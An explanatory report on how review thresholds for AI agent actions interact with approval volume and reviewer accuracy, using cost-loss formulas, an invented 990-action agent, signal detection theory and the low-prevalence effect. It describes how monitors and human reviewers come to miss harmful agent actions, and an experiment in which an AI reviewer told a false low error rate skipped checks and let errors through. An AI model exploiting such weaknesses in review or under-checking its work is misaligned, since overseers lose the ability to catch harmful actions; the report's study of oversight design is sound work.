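# How Review Thresholds, Approval Volume and Reviewer Accuracy Affect One Another

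## How is a review threshold set when the reviewer's error rates are treated as fixed?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Some of these actions can do irreversible damage. In a common safeguard, an automated check estimates the risk of each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is high enough, the system holds the action until a human reviewer approves or rejects it. Otherwise, the action goes ahead without human review.

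In this report, the *risk score* is the estimated probability that a proposed action is harmful. The *review threshold* is the risk score above which the system holds an action for approval, so lowering the threshold means reviewing more. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, implements both. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one component that rates each tool call as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and another that decides whether the user must approve it. The agent waits for the user's answer when the rating is above a configurable level, and may try something safer if the user rejects the action. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) instead uses a weighted sum of scores for the tool, its arguments and the context, and requires approval once the sum reaches a set value. Neither a grade nor a weighted sum is a probability,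 so an operator who wants to weigh the burden of review against the risk of harm has to convert it into one by checking how often actions with a given score turn out to be harmful.

A threshold can also be a rule about categories of action. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists file reads as needing no approval, and shell commands and file edits as needing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and reserves human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Adding a category to those that require review is a coarse way of lowering the threshold. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) keeps categorical bans separate from the risk score, which only determines whether an otherwise permitted action needs an extra approval or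 additional logging.

In some products, people now see far fewer of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes replacing per-action prompts with an automated classifier that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so someone has to choose which actions a person sees.

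### Four quantities that describe the review

On a hypothetical day, 100 actions reach the reviewer. Ten are harmful, and the reviewer stops nine of them. The reviewer also stops 18 of the 90 harmless actions.

- The *review volume*, the number of actions sent to the reviewer in a given period, is 100 a day.
- The *base rate*, the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, is 10%.
- The *hit rate*, the share of harmful reviewed actions that the reviewer stops, is 90%.
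- The *false-rejection rate*, the share of harmless reviewed actions that the reviewer stops, is 20%.

The hit rate is calculated only from harmful actions, and the false-rejection rate only from harmless ones. Sending the reviewer more harmless actions therefore doesn't by itself change either rate. The rates change only if the reviewer behaves differently, and the standard rule for setting a threshold assumes that this doesn't happen.

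### The fixed-rate rule

A proposed action has a risk p of being harmful, and a harmful action causes a loss L. If the system executes the action without review, the expected loss is pL.

Sending the action to the reviewer has three costs. The review itself costs c, in the reviewer's time and in delay to the agent. With probability p the action is harmful, and a reviewer with hit rate h lets it through with probability 1 − h, which adds p(1 − h)L. With probability 1 − p the action is harmless, and a reviewer with false-rejection rate f wrongly stops it with probability f. If a wrong rejection costs B, that adds (1 − p)fB. Review pays when the expected loss without it is larger:

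pL > c + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fB

Subtracting p(1 − h)L from both sides leaves the harm that review averts on the left and the price of review on the right:

phL > c + (1 − p)fB

Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

p > (c + fB) / (hL + fB)

The right-hand side is the *fixed-rate threshold*, the threshold that would be best if the reviewer's error rates never changed. In the numerator, c + fB is the expected cost of reviewing an action that is certainly harmless. In the denominator, hL is the expected harm averted by reviewing an action that is certainly harmful. The denominator also includes fB because only harmless actions can be wrongly rejected, so the expected cost of wrong rejections falls as p rises.

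The rule is older than AI agents. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive the same expression for diagnostic tests, with a test's sensitivity in place of h and its false-positive rate in place of f. They trace it to Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which defines a "testing" threshold as the probability of disease below which a physician should neither test nor treat.

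With a perfect reviewer, h is 1, f is 0 and the rule becomes p > c/L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model and gives an example in which the chance of a fault is 30%. Review is then worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss it prevents, but not if it costs 40%.

The threshold rises as the reviewer makes more mistakes. A lower h shrinks the denominator, because each review averts less harm. A higher f adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which moves the fraction closer to 1 if it starts below 1. If hL is no larger than c, the fraction is at least 1 and no action is worth reviewing, however risky it is. An operator who learns that the reviewer has been missing harmful actions therefore has a reason to send fewer actions for review, even if sending more feels safer, because each review has become less valuable while c has not changed.

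### An illustrative agent with 990 actions a day

One invented example serves throughout. Its numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and they estimate nothing about any real agent.

The agent proposes 990 actions a day, with risks between 0.01 and 1. Their density is 10/p², so the number of actions in any band of risk is the area under that curve across the band. Low-risk actions dominate: 500 of the 990 have a risk between 1% and 2%, and only ten have a risk above 50%. Integrating the density from a threshold t up to 1 gives the number of actions above the threshold:

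10(1/t − 1)

Weighting each action by its risk before integrating gives the number of harmful actions to expect among them:

10 · ln(1/t)

At t = 0.01, the bottom of the range, these formulas return all 990 actions and about 46 expected harms.

Let a harmful action cost L = 100 and a review cost c = 2, in the same arbitrary unit, so that one harm costs as much as fifty reviews. Let the hit rate be h = 0.9. Wrong rejections cost nothing (B = 0), as if the agent could always find an equally good alternative at once. The rule then gives

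t = 2 / (0.9 × 100) = 0.0222

and the reviewer sees 10(45 − 1) = 440 actions a day. Those 440 contain about 38 of the 46 expected harms. An action exactly at the threshold shows why the line falls there: reviewing it averts 0.0222 × 0.9 × 100 = 2 units of expected harm, which is what the review costs.

If the hit rate stays at 0.9, this threshold gives the lowest daily loss, about 2,059 units: 880 for reviews, 381 for harms that the reviewer misses and 799 for harms below the threshold. The loss would be about 4,605 if the operator reviewed nothing and about 2,441 if it reviewed all 990 actions. The 2,059 figure assumes that a reviewer who faces 440 actions a day would still stop 90% of the harmful ones, which may not be true.

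The best review volume is sensitive to the hit rate, h. With B at zero, it is 500h − 10 reviews a day in this example, so it rises by 50 for every ten-percentage-point increase in h.

| Hit rate | Fixed-rate threshold | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0200 | 490 |
| 0.9 | 0.0222 | 440 |
| 0.7 | 0.0286 | 340 |
| 0.5 | 0.0400 | 240 |
| 0.3 | 0.0667 | 140 |

False rejections can matter as much once each one counts as a loss. If the hit rate stays at 0.9 and each false rejection counts as a loss of 10 units, a false-rejection rate of 5% gives a threshold of 0.028 and 352 reviews a day. At a rate of 20%, the threshold rises to 0.043 and reviews fall to 220 a day.

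A positive B also opens an option that the example leaves out, blocking an action without review. In the medical counterpart, Pauker and Kassirer had a second threshold, the probability of disease above which a physician should treat without testing. In the notation used here, Böttcher and Felder's formula for this threshold is ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − h)L + (1 − f)B). With B = 10 and f = 5%, it is about 0.38, so the system would block anything riskier and send the reviewer only the actions between 0.028 and 0.38. With B = 0, blocking loses nothing, so blocking everything the agent proposes would minimize expected loss. The example therefore allows only two options, executing an action or reviewing it.

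### Fixed reviewers in recent work

The simplest way to hold a reviewer's error rates fixed is to set them at zero. Muric and Minton (2026) do this in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, which uses two thresholds. A classifier decides the cases with very low or very high scores, and the cases in between go to a person who classifies every one correctly, at a cost of one unit per case. More review can therefore never make a decision worse. In one of their simulations, reviewing 20% of all decisions raises the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, to about 0.93, and further review improves it less and less. Muric and Minton say that the perfect reviewer is a deliberate simplification and that the extension to imperfect reviewers is straightforward, which is true for a reviewer with a constant error rate.

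Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a version with such a constant. A machine reads a field in an invoice or a bank statement, and a person may check it. After the check, an error remains with probability r, whatever the field's risk p was beforehand, so review is worthwhile when p > r + c/L. With c/L at 2% and r at 1%, the threshold is 3%. Reviewer error adds a fixed amount to this threshold, whereas in the rule above the expected harm from misses grows with p. In both cases, a worse reviewer means a higher threshold. Lonkar notes that a practical model may need to account for differences in skill, correlated errors and queueing delay. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how r behaves.

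Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) come closest to the full rule in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. Their classifier predicts whether a stretch of the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon, and an expert can review the prediction. In their illustrative costs, a missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. The expert is right with probability a on warm and cool days alike, so h = a and f = 1 − a. A perfect expert should review a day that the classifier calls safe if the risk that it will be too warm exceeds 1%. For an expert who is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 1.4%.

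Their proof that extra review capacity brings diminishing returns, and never a loss, relies on each additional case sent to the expert changing the total cost by an amount that does not depend on which other cases the expert receives. This condition fails if a longer or safer queue makes people less careful. An extra case would then bring its own small benefit but lower the value of every other review that day, and comparing actions one at a time cannot capture the second effect.

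Testing several values of the constant does not solve this problem. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks in the American food-assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI system flags, then repeats the simulation at 60% and 100%. With AI-only review, 17 jurisdictions reach the target error rate at 60% and 21 at 100%. The comparison shows how much reviewer skill matters, but within each run that skill stays the same however many cases arrive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which uses a cost model to decide where to require approval for agent actions, has no term for reviewer error in its cost formula and counts harm only from actions that nobody reviewed.

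Papers in this literature often, but not always, treat the reviewer's error rates as fixed. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who decides how long to spend on each AI-written draft while other tasks wait. As the queue grows, time spent on one draft holds up more work, so the reviewer lets more drafts go out unchecked and spends less time on the rest. Volume therefore changes both the threshold and the thoroughness of each review, because the reviewer responds rationally to congestion. The model leaves open whether people also become less accurate involuntarily, for example because they are tired or because harmful items are rare in the queue.

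The review threshold determines how many actions reach the reviewer and what share of them are harmful (the base rate). The volume and base rate may change the reviewer's hit rate and false-rejection rate. The rule that set the threshold uses both of those rates, so if either changes, the best threshold changes too.

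## What changes in the review queue when the threshold is lowered?

Lowering the review threshold makes the queue longer and harmful actions a smaller share of it. This fall in the base rate is called *dilution*. It happens even if the agent and the reviewer stay the same, because a lower threshold adds lower-risk actions to the queue.

### The next action is less risky than the average one

The proof assumes that the risk score is calibrated and informative. A score is calibrated if 2% of the actions scored at 2% are harmful, and likewise at every other level. It is informative if it separates riskier actions from safer ones. With such a score and a threshold t, every action in the queue has a risk of at least t and some have more, so their average risk, which is the base rate, is above t. If the operator lowers the threshold slightly, the added actions have a risk just below t. That is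 less than the queue's average, so the base rate falls.

In symbols, let n(t) be the density of actions at risk t, V(t) the review volume and H(t) the expected number of harmful actions in the queue. The base rate is

b(t) = H(t) / V(t)

A small cut dt in the threshold adds n(t)·dt actions, of which t·n(t)·dt are harmful. Differentiating the ratio gives

db/dt = n(t) · (b(t) − t) / V(t)

Since b(t) is larger than t, the right-hand side is positive wherever lowering the threshold adds actions to the queue, so the base rate falls as the threshold falls.

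The table gives the figures for the illustrative agent. The last column shows what share of the actions added to the queue at each lower threshold is harmful.

| Review threshold | Reviews per day | Expected harms in the queue | Base rate | Harmful share of the added actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 23 | 25.6% | – |
| 0.05 | 190 | 30 | 15.8% | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 490 | 39 | 8.0% | 3.1% |
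| 0.01 | 990 | 46 | 4.7% | 1.4% |

Each halving of the threshold adds about seven expected harms to the review queue, but the number of extra reviews needed to reach them keeps growing. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 adds 100 reviews, and lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 500.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) applies the same model to police searches of cars. An officer searches a driver whose estimated chance of carrying contraband exceeds a threshold, and the share of searches that find contraband is the average risk of the drivers searched. This average can be much higher than the risk of a driver who only just qualifies for a search. The same gap can mislead an operator deciding whether to review more. At a threshold of 0.02, the illustrative queue has a base rate of 8%, but the next action added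 has only a 2% chance of being harmful.

Bowel-cancer screening shows dilution on a larger scale. The usual test measures blood in a stool sample, and people above a cut-off have a colonoscopy. *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT)* compares cut-offs from screening programmes around the world, applied to a hypothetical 100,000 people of whom 700 have cancer. The strictest cut-off leads to 2,636 colonoscopies and finds 389 cancers, about one in every seven procedures. The loosest leads to 17,598 colonoscopies and finds 687 cancers, about one in 26 overall and one in 50 among the additional procedures.

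The last reduction in a threshold can add positive tests without finding any more cancers. *Faecal Immunochemical Testing to Detect Colorectal Cancer in Symptomatic Patients* reports patient counts at different thresholds. Cutting the threshold from 100 to 10 micrograms raises the number of positive tests from 458 to 1,422 and the number of cancers among them from 40 to 70. The step from 11 to 10 micrograms adds 96 of those positive tests and none of the cancers.

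### Base rates in practice may be much lower

The illustrative agent is probably more dangerous than most real ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review because they crossed the boundary of a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can work freely. An automated reviewer denied seven of them. In its main safety tests, the reviewer stopped at least 90% of dangerous actions. If it did as well on these 720, no more than about 1.1% of them were dangerous, even if all seven denials were correct. The true share could be far smaller, because the same reviewer denied 0.9% of a sample of actions that users had approved. At that rate, false rejections alone would produce six or seven denials in 720.

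Approval rates alone don't measure the base rate of harmful actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they may have approved some harmful actions without noticing.

Dangerous actions are rare, so real examples are hard to collect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing a two-stage classifier on only 52 of them, along with 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The first stage, a fast filter, flags 8.5% of the ordinary calls and misses 6.6% of the dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged calls, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

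Suppose, for illustration, that one call in 1,000 is dangerous and that a person reviews what the classifier flags. Out of 10,000 calls, the full classifier would send the reviewer about 48, of which eight would be dangerous, a base rate of 17%. The fast filter alone would send about 859, of which nine would be dangerous, a base rate of 1.1%. The reviewer would have to read about 810 more calls to see one more dangerous one.

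### What governs the speed of dilution

How quickly the base rate falls depends first on how the risks are distributed. For the illustrative agent, the number of actions rises smoothly as risk falls, so every cut in the threshold lowers the base rate a little further. Simoiu and colleagues also describe drivers who fall into two groups, one with a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the other with a 75% chance. An agent with 49 actions at 75% and 941 at 1% would match the illustrative agent's daily totals of 990 actions and about 46 expected harms. Its operator could lower the threshold from 0.70 to 0.02 without changing the queue, which would hold 49 actions at a base rate of 75%. Just below 0.01, the other 941 actions would enter the queue and the base rate would drop to 4.7%.

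Muric and Minton found this kind of clustering in a system that decides whether two records refer to the same entity. Most of its scores were close to 0 or 1, with the larger cluster near 0. An operator with scores like these may see no dilution over a wide range of thresholds, then a great deal after one small change.

How much a lower threshold can dilute the queue depends on how well the score predicts harm. To show how well a score predicts an event, medical statisticians use a predictiveness curve. They rank people from lowest to highest predicted risk and plot the risk at each rank. *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency* explains that the curve for an uninformative predictor is a flat line at the overall frequency of the event. A threshold on such a score selects either every action or none, so an operator who wants to review only some has to pick them at random.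 In the illustrative example, 90 random actions would contain about four expected harms instead of 23. Their base rate would be 4.7%, the same as for all 990, so adding more random actions would not dilute the queue.

With a better score, the queue starts at a higher base rate, but the rate always falls to 4.7% once everything is reviewed. Dilution is therefore partly a sign that the score works, since the most dangerous actions are already at the front. Improving the score can also change the review volume even if the threshold stays the same. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* notes that adding genetic information to a disease model may push more people above a given risk threshold.

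Miscalibration also changes the speed. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) proves that the average true risk of the cases below a threshold equals their average score plus their average calibration error, and that the same is true of the cases above it. An operator who estimates the queue's base rate from the scores alone will therefore be wrong by exactly the average calibration error in the queue. As a simple check, if the queue's true base rate is lower than the threshold, the scores must be overestimating its risk on average.

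Lowering the threshold can still dilute the queue when the scores are quite miscalibrated, because the added actions only need to be less risky on average than those already in it. In the illustrative example, the 500 actions with scores between 1% and 2% have an average score of 1.4%. If their actual risk were twice that, reviewing them would still lower the base rate from 8.0% to 5.4%. Their risk would have to be nearly six times their average score to leave the base rate unchanged.

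Lowering the threshold dilutes the queue more slowly when a model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. *Integrated Deep Learning Surveillance of Unknown Pathogens with Pandemic Potential* reports a disease-screening model that tends to make both errors. A queue built on such scores would start with fewer harmful cases than the scores imply, and the share of harmful cases would fall less as the queue grew.

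### A safer agent can also lower the base rate

The base rate can also fall when the threshold hasn't changed. Suppose a new version of the illustrative agent proposes the same 990 actions, each with half its former risk, and the threshold stays at 0.02. If the score reflects the improvement, the queue shrinks from 490 actions to 240 and the base rate falls from 8.0% to 6.7%. If the operator forgets to update the score, the queue stays at 490 and the base rate halves to 4.0%.

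If the agent proposes about as many actions as before, the number of reviews helps distinguish these cases from dilution. Lowering the threshold adds reviews and sends more harmful actions to the reviewer. In the example, the safer agent adds no reviews, and the reviewer sees fewer harmful actions because the agent proposes fewer.

The threshold can't be determined from volume and base rate alone. Simoiu and colleagues describe a hypothetical group of drivers in which police search 64% of drivers and find contraband in 44% of those searches. Both figures could result from a threshold of 35% under one distribution of risk, or from a threshold of 25% if risk is more spread out.

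Other safeguards can also change the base rate of harm in the review queue. Anthropic used a model to re-grade Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier blocks risky actions. Differences between the users or tasks in the two groups may explain part of the gap.

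### Why a rejection becomes less reliable

Dilution makes each rejection less trustworthy even if the reviewer works exactly as before. With base rate b, hit rate h and false-rejection rate f, the share of rejections that are correct is

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The numerator is the number of harmful actions the reviewer stops, and the denominator is the number of all actions the reviewer stops, harmful or harmless. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor AI agents, uses this formula to estimate how trustworthy a monitor's warnings would be at a realistic base rate.

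The table applies it to a reviewer with a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-rejection rate of 0.05. The first four base rates come from the illustrative agent, and the last two represent a safer agent.

| Base rate | Correct rejections per 1,000 reviews | Wrong rejections per 1,000 reviews | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6% | 217 | 37 | 85% |
| 15.8% | 134 | 42 | 76% |
| 8.0% | 68 | 46 | 60% |
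| 4.7% | 40 | 48 | 45% |
| 1.0% | 8.5 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 1.7% |

With automated detectors, too, a larger share of alarms are false when the problem they look for is rarer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector that catches 63% of failed agent runs and raises a false alarm on 10% of successful ones. In the test data, where 87% of runs failed, nearly all its alarms were correct. At a failure rate of 5%, only 25% would be correct, and at 1%, only 6%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that one such detector would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of runs contained an attack.

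A rejection that is probably wrong can still be worth making. If a harmful action does 100 units of harm and a wrong rejection does 10, as in one version of the illustrative example, rejections prevent more harm than they cause on average as long as more than 9% of them are correct. The reviewer in the table meets that standard until the base rate falls to about 0.6%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh the comments of an automated code reviewer in a similar way, but also count the effort of checking each comment. They chose to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool.

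A reviewer's accuracy really changes when they treat a given action differently, perhaps because harmful actions have become rare or the queue long. But the hit rate and false-rejection rate are averages over the whole queue, so they can also change when the reviewer has not. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* finds that several detectors flag difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. If human reviewers do the same, and lower-risk actions are more obviously harmless, adding those actions to the queue will reduce the average false-rejection rate. Suppose the reviewer in the table wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions with scores above 0.10 but only 2% of those with scores below it. At a threshold of 0.01, 65% of rejections would then be correct instead of 45%.

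The hit rate can shift in the same way if harmful actions with low scores are harder for the reviewer to recognise. Half of the illustrative agent's 46 expected harms have scores above 0.10. If the reviewer stops 85% of those and 60% of the rest, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the measured hit rate from 85% to 72.5%, even though the reviewer would treat any given action the same as before.

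## Why do reviewers miss more when harmful cases are rare?

In visual search experiments, people look through images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage, and they miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Prevalence* is the share of images that contain a target, which is another name for the base rate. If people who review an agent's actions behave the same way, diluting their queue with harmless actions makes them more likely to approve a harmful one.

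Some of the increase in misses would occur even with an ideal reviewer. When harm is rare, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before rejecting an action and to spend less time looking for that evidence. Either change lowers the hit rate.

### The best criterion rises as the base rate falls

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's judgment as a noisy measurement. Suppose that reading an action leaves the reviewer with some level of suspicion, x, which varies around 0 for harmless actions and around a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), for harmful ones. In both cases, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance d′ is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, or how well they can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

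The two curves overlap, so some harmless actions look more suspicious than some harmful ones. The reviewer has to choose a criterion, k, and reject every action with x above it. This choice determines both error rates:

h = Φ(d′ − k)

f = Φ(−k)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A stricter criterion (a higher k) lowers both the hit rate and the false-rejection rate.

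As before, a harmful action causes a loss L and a wrong rejection costs B. Once the reviewer has read the action, rejecting it pays when

P(harmful | x) · L > P(harmless | x) · B

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of harm after reading are the odds before reading, b/(1 − b), times the likelihood ratio, which for these two curves is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Substituting this and solving for x gives the best criterion:

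k = d′/2 + (1/d′) · ln[((1 − b)/b) · (B/L)]

The base rate b appears only in the logarithm, and k rises whenever b falls. If L is ten times B, following the formula means rejecting any action that has more than a 1-in-11 (about 9%) chance of being harmful after the reviewer has read it. This cut-off is the same at every base rate, but when harm is rarer, an action starts with a lower chance of being harmful, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence to reject it.

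The table applies the formula to a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, again with L ten times B. The first four base rates come from the illustrative agent at review thresholds of 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. (Earlier tables rounded the fourth, 4.65%, to 4.7%.)

| Base rate | Best criterion | Hit rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.6% | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 15.8% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
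| 8.0% | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 4.65% | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 1.0% | 2.15 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 3.30 | 0.10 | below 0.001 |

The reviewer in every row is equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the ideal hit rate from 0.95 to 0.74.

The lower hit rate is worth accepting because it avoids so many wrong rejections. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the reviewer keeps the criterion that was best at 0.10. Out of 990 actions a day, the reviewer would stop about 44 of the 46 harmful ones and wrongly reject 332 harmless ones. With L = 100 and B = 10, the total loss from those errors is about 3,560 units. With the stricter criterion, the reviewer stops only 34 harmful actions, missing about five times as many as before, but wrongly rejects only 82 harmless ones, which reduces the total loss to about 2,020 units.

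The hit rate drops more for less sensitive reviewers. Over the same two base rates, it would fall from 0.97 to 0.90 for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3, and from 0.96 to 0.41 for one with a sensitivity of 1, because a reviewer who learns little from reading an action has to rely mostly on the base rate. The drop also depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful action than to reject a harmless one. If it is 100 times worse, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 should let the hit rate fall only from 0.997 to 0.96. But that reviewer would also reject 42% of harmless actions at the lower base rate, which few users would tolerate.

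### The best search gets shorter

The criterion determines what the reviewer does with evidence they already have. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a person should spend looking for evidence. In the model, a worker checks a draft written by an AI system, and a share b of drafts contain an error. If there is an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance that the worker still hasn't found it after T minutes is e^(−T/κ). Repairing an error takes R minutes. An error that the worker misses adds M minutes of work later.

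The value of one more minute of checking is the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by the saving from finding it:

b · (M − R) · e^(−T/κ) / κ

The worker should stop when this falls to one minute, because further checking would then cost more time than it saves. Solving for T gives

T = κ · ln(b/b₀), where b₀ = κ/(M − R)

Below the error rate b₀, checking isn't worthwhile at all. Above it, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate.

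Lijo illustrates the model with κ = 5, R = 10 and M = 600, which puts b₀ at about 0.85%. When the base rate b falls from 25.6% to 4.65%, the time a reviewer should spend on each item falls from about 17 minutes to about 8.5, and the hit rate, 1 − b₀/b, falls from 97% to 82%. Undetected errors make up 0.85% of all reviewed items at both base rates, so an operator who tracked only that figure would not see the hit rate fall.

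If 1.1% of an agent's actions were dangerous, the rough ceiling suggested by OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the best review under the model would take 1.3 minutes and catch 23% of them. But the model's parameters describe a written brief and can't be applied directly to an agent's commands, since 990 reviews a day at 8.5 minutes each would take 140 hours. The logarithm also depends on errors turning up at a steady rate during the search. For any pattern of detection, Lijo proves the weaker result that a worker who thinks errors are rarer never has a reason to check for longer.

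In this model, the time a worker spends on each check depends on the error rate they believe in. If the true rate is high enough and the worker underestimates it tenfold, each check is about 12 minutes shorter, but the extra errors raise the total loss by 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold raises it by only about 7 minutes. A reviewer who isn't sure how dangerous an agent is should therefore lean towards overestimating the danger.

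Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, by looking up one line of a filing at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that reached the client as 10 hours lost. On that basis, checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

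The reviewer checked more as the error rate rose when Lijo told it the true rate, but in an all-or-nothing way. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. From 10% upwards, it checked every line every time. Lijo then took 40 drafts from a set with a true error rate of 30% and told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when he told it the truth, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate.

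All of those misses happened because the reviewer checked less. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Operators therefore have a reason to be careful about what they tell automated reviewers about an agent's safety. However, the experiment covers only one model on one task, with the costs written into the instructions.

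### When a sensible adjustment becomes a mistake

Both calculations use a single base rate, b, for the whole queue, which is the best a reviewer can do if every action looks equally risky beforehand. In the systems considered here, however, each action already has a risk score, p, and a reviewer who sees it can use p instead of b in either formula. The best criterion for an action with a 20% risk then depends on that 20%, however many safe actions are in the queue. With Lijo's parameters, the best checking time for that action is likewise about 16 minutes whether the queue holds 90 actions or 990.

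A reviewer who judges each action by its own risk therefore has no reason to treat dangerous actions less carefully when the operator adds safer ones, whereas a reviewer who applies one criterion to the whole queue will treat them less carefully. The table compares the two reviewers for the illustrative agent, with a sensitivity of 2 and a miss counted as ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. It assumes that the score is calibrated and that reading the action gives the reviewer evidence the score doesn't contain.

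| Reviewer | Review threshold | Harms stopped among actions scored above 0.10 | All harms stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies one criterion | 0.10 | 22 of 23 | 22 | 24 |
| Applies one criterion | 0.01 | 17 of 23 | 34 | 82 |
| Uses each action's risk | 0.10 | 22 of 23 | 22 | 20 |
| Uses each action's risk | 0.01 | 22 of 23 | 37 | 60 |

When the reviewer uses one criterion for every action, lowering the threshold still increases the number of harms stopped, from 22 to 34 a day. But the reviewer now misses five of the riskiest harmful actions, which they used to catch. A reviewer who uses each action's individual risk still catches all five and makes fewer wrong rejections.

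An average hit rate can hide this difference. For the reviewer who uses individual risks, the average falls from 95% to 81%, because the harmful actions added to the queue have low scores and the reviewer applies a stricter criterion to them. An operator would have to compare hit rates for actions in the same band of risk before and after the change to find out whether a reviewer uses a single criterion.

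Reviewers who are shown the score may ignore it or not believe it. They may also count the same evidence twice if the features that raised the score are the ones that make the action look suspicious.

### Experiments with people

Across a wide range of tasks, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers made targets rarer and changed nothing else. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Medical imaging researchers were the first to study how rarity affects detection, and cognitive psychologists took up the question later because of airport baggage screening. The founding paper is *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research that followed.

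The effect has proved hard to remove. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, describe seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Having two people search together, forcing slower responses and adding other, more common targets did not help. People found more of the rare targets only when the experiment included bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on each answer, but they also raised more false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay reduced the effect.

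Beliefs about prevalence can change people's performance even when the true rate stays the same. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues responded to 20% of participants' correct "no target" answers by falsely telling them they had missed a target. The participants then found more real targets and raised more false alarms. This is the closest human counterpart to Lijo's test, although here the false information made people think targets were more common.

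A meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1–30%) with medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications. People used a much stricter criterion when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

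The direction of the criterion shift is more certain than its size. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also found about 140 eligible comparisons but could analyse fewer than half, because the others lacked the necessary data. We also can't tell from a shift of 1.80 whether people over-adjust. It is measured in standard deviations of effects in the experiments, so it can't be compared with the shift in the ideal criterion in the illustrative example, which is measured on a scale of evidence.

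#### Radiologists and airport screeners

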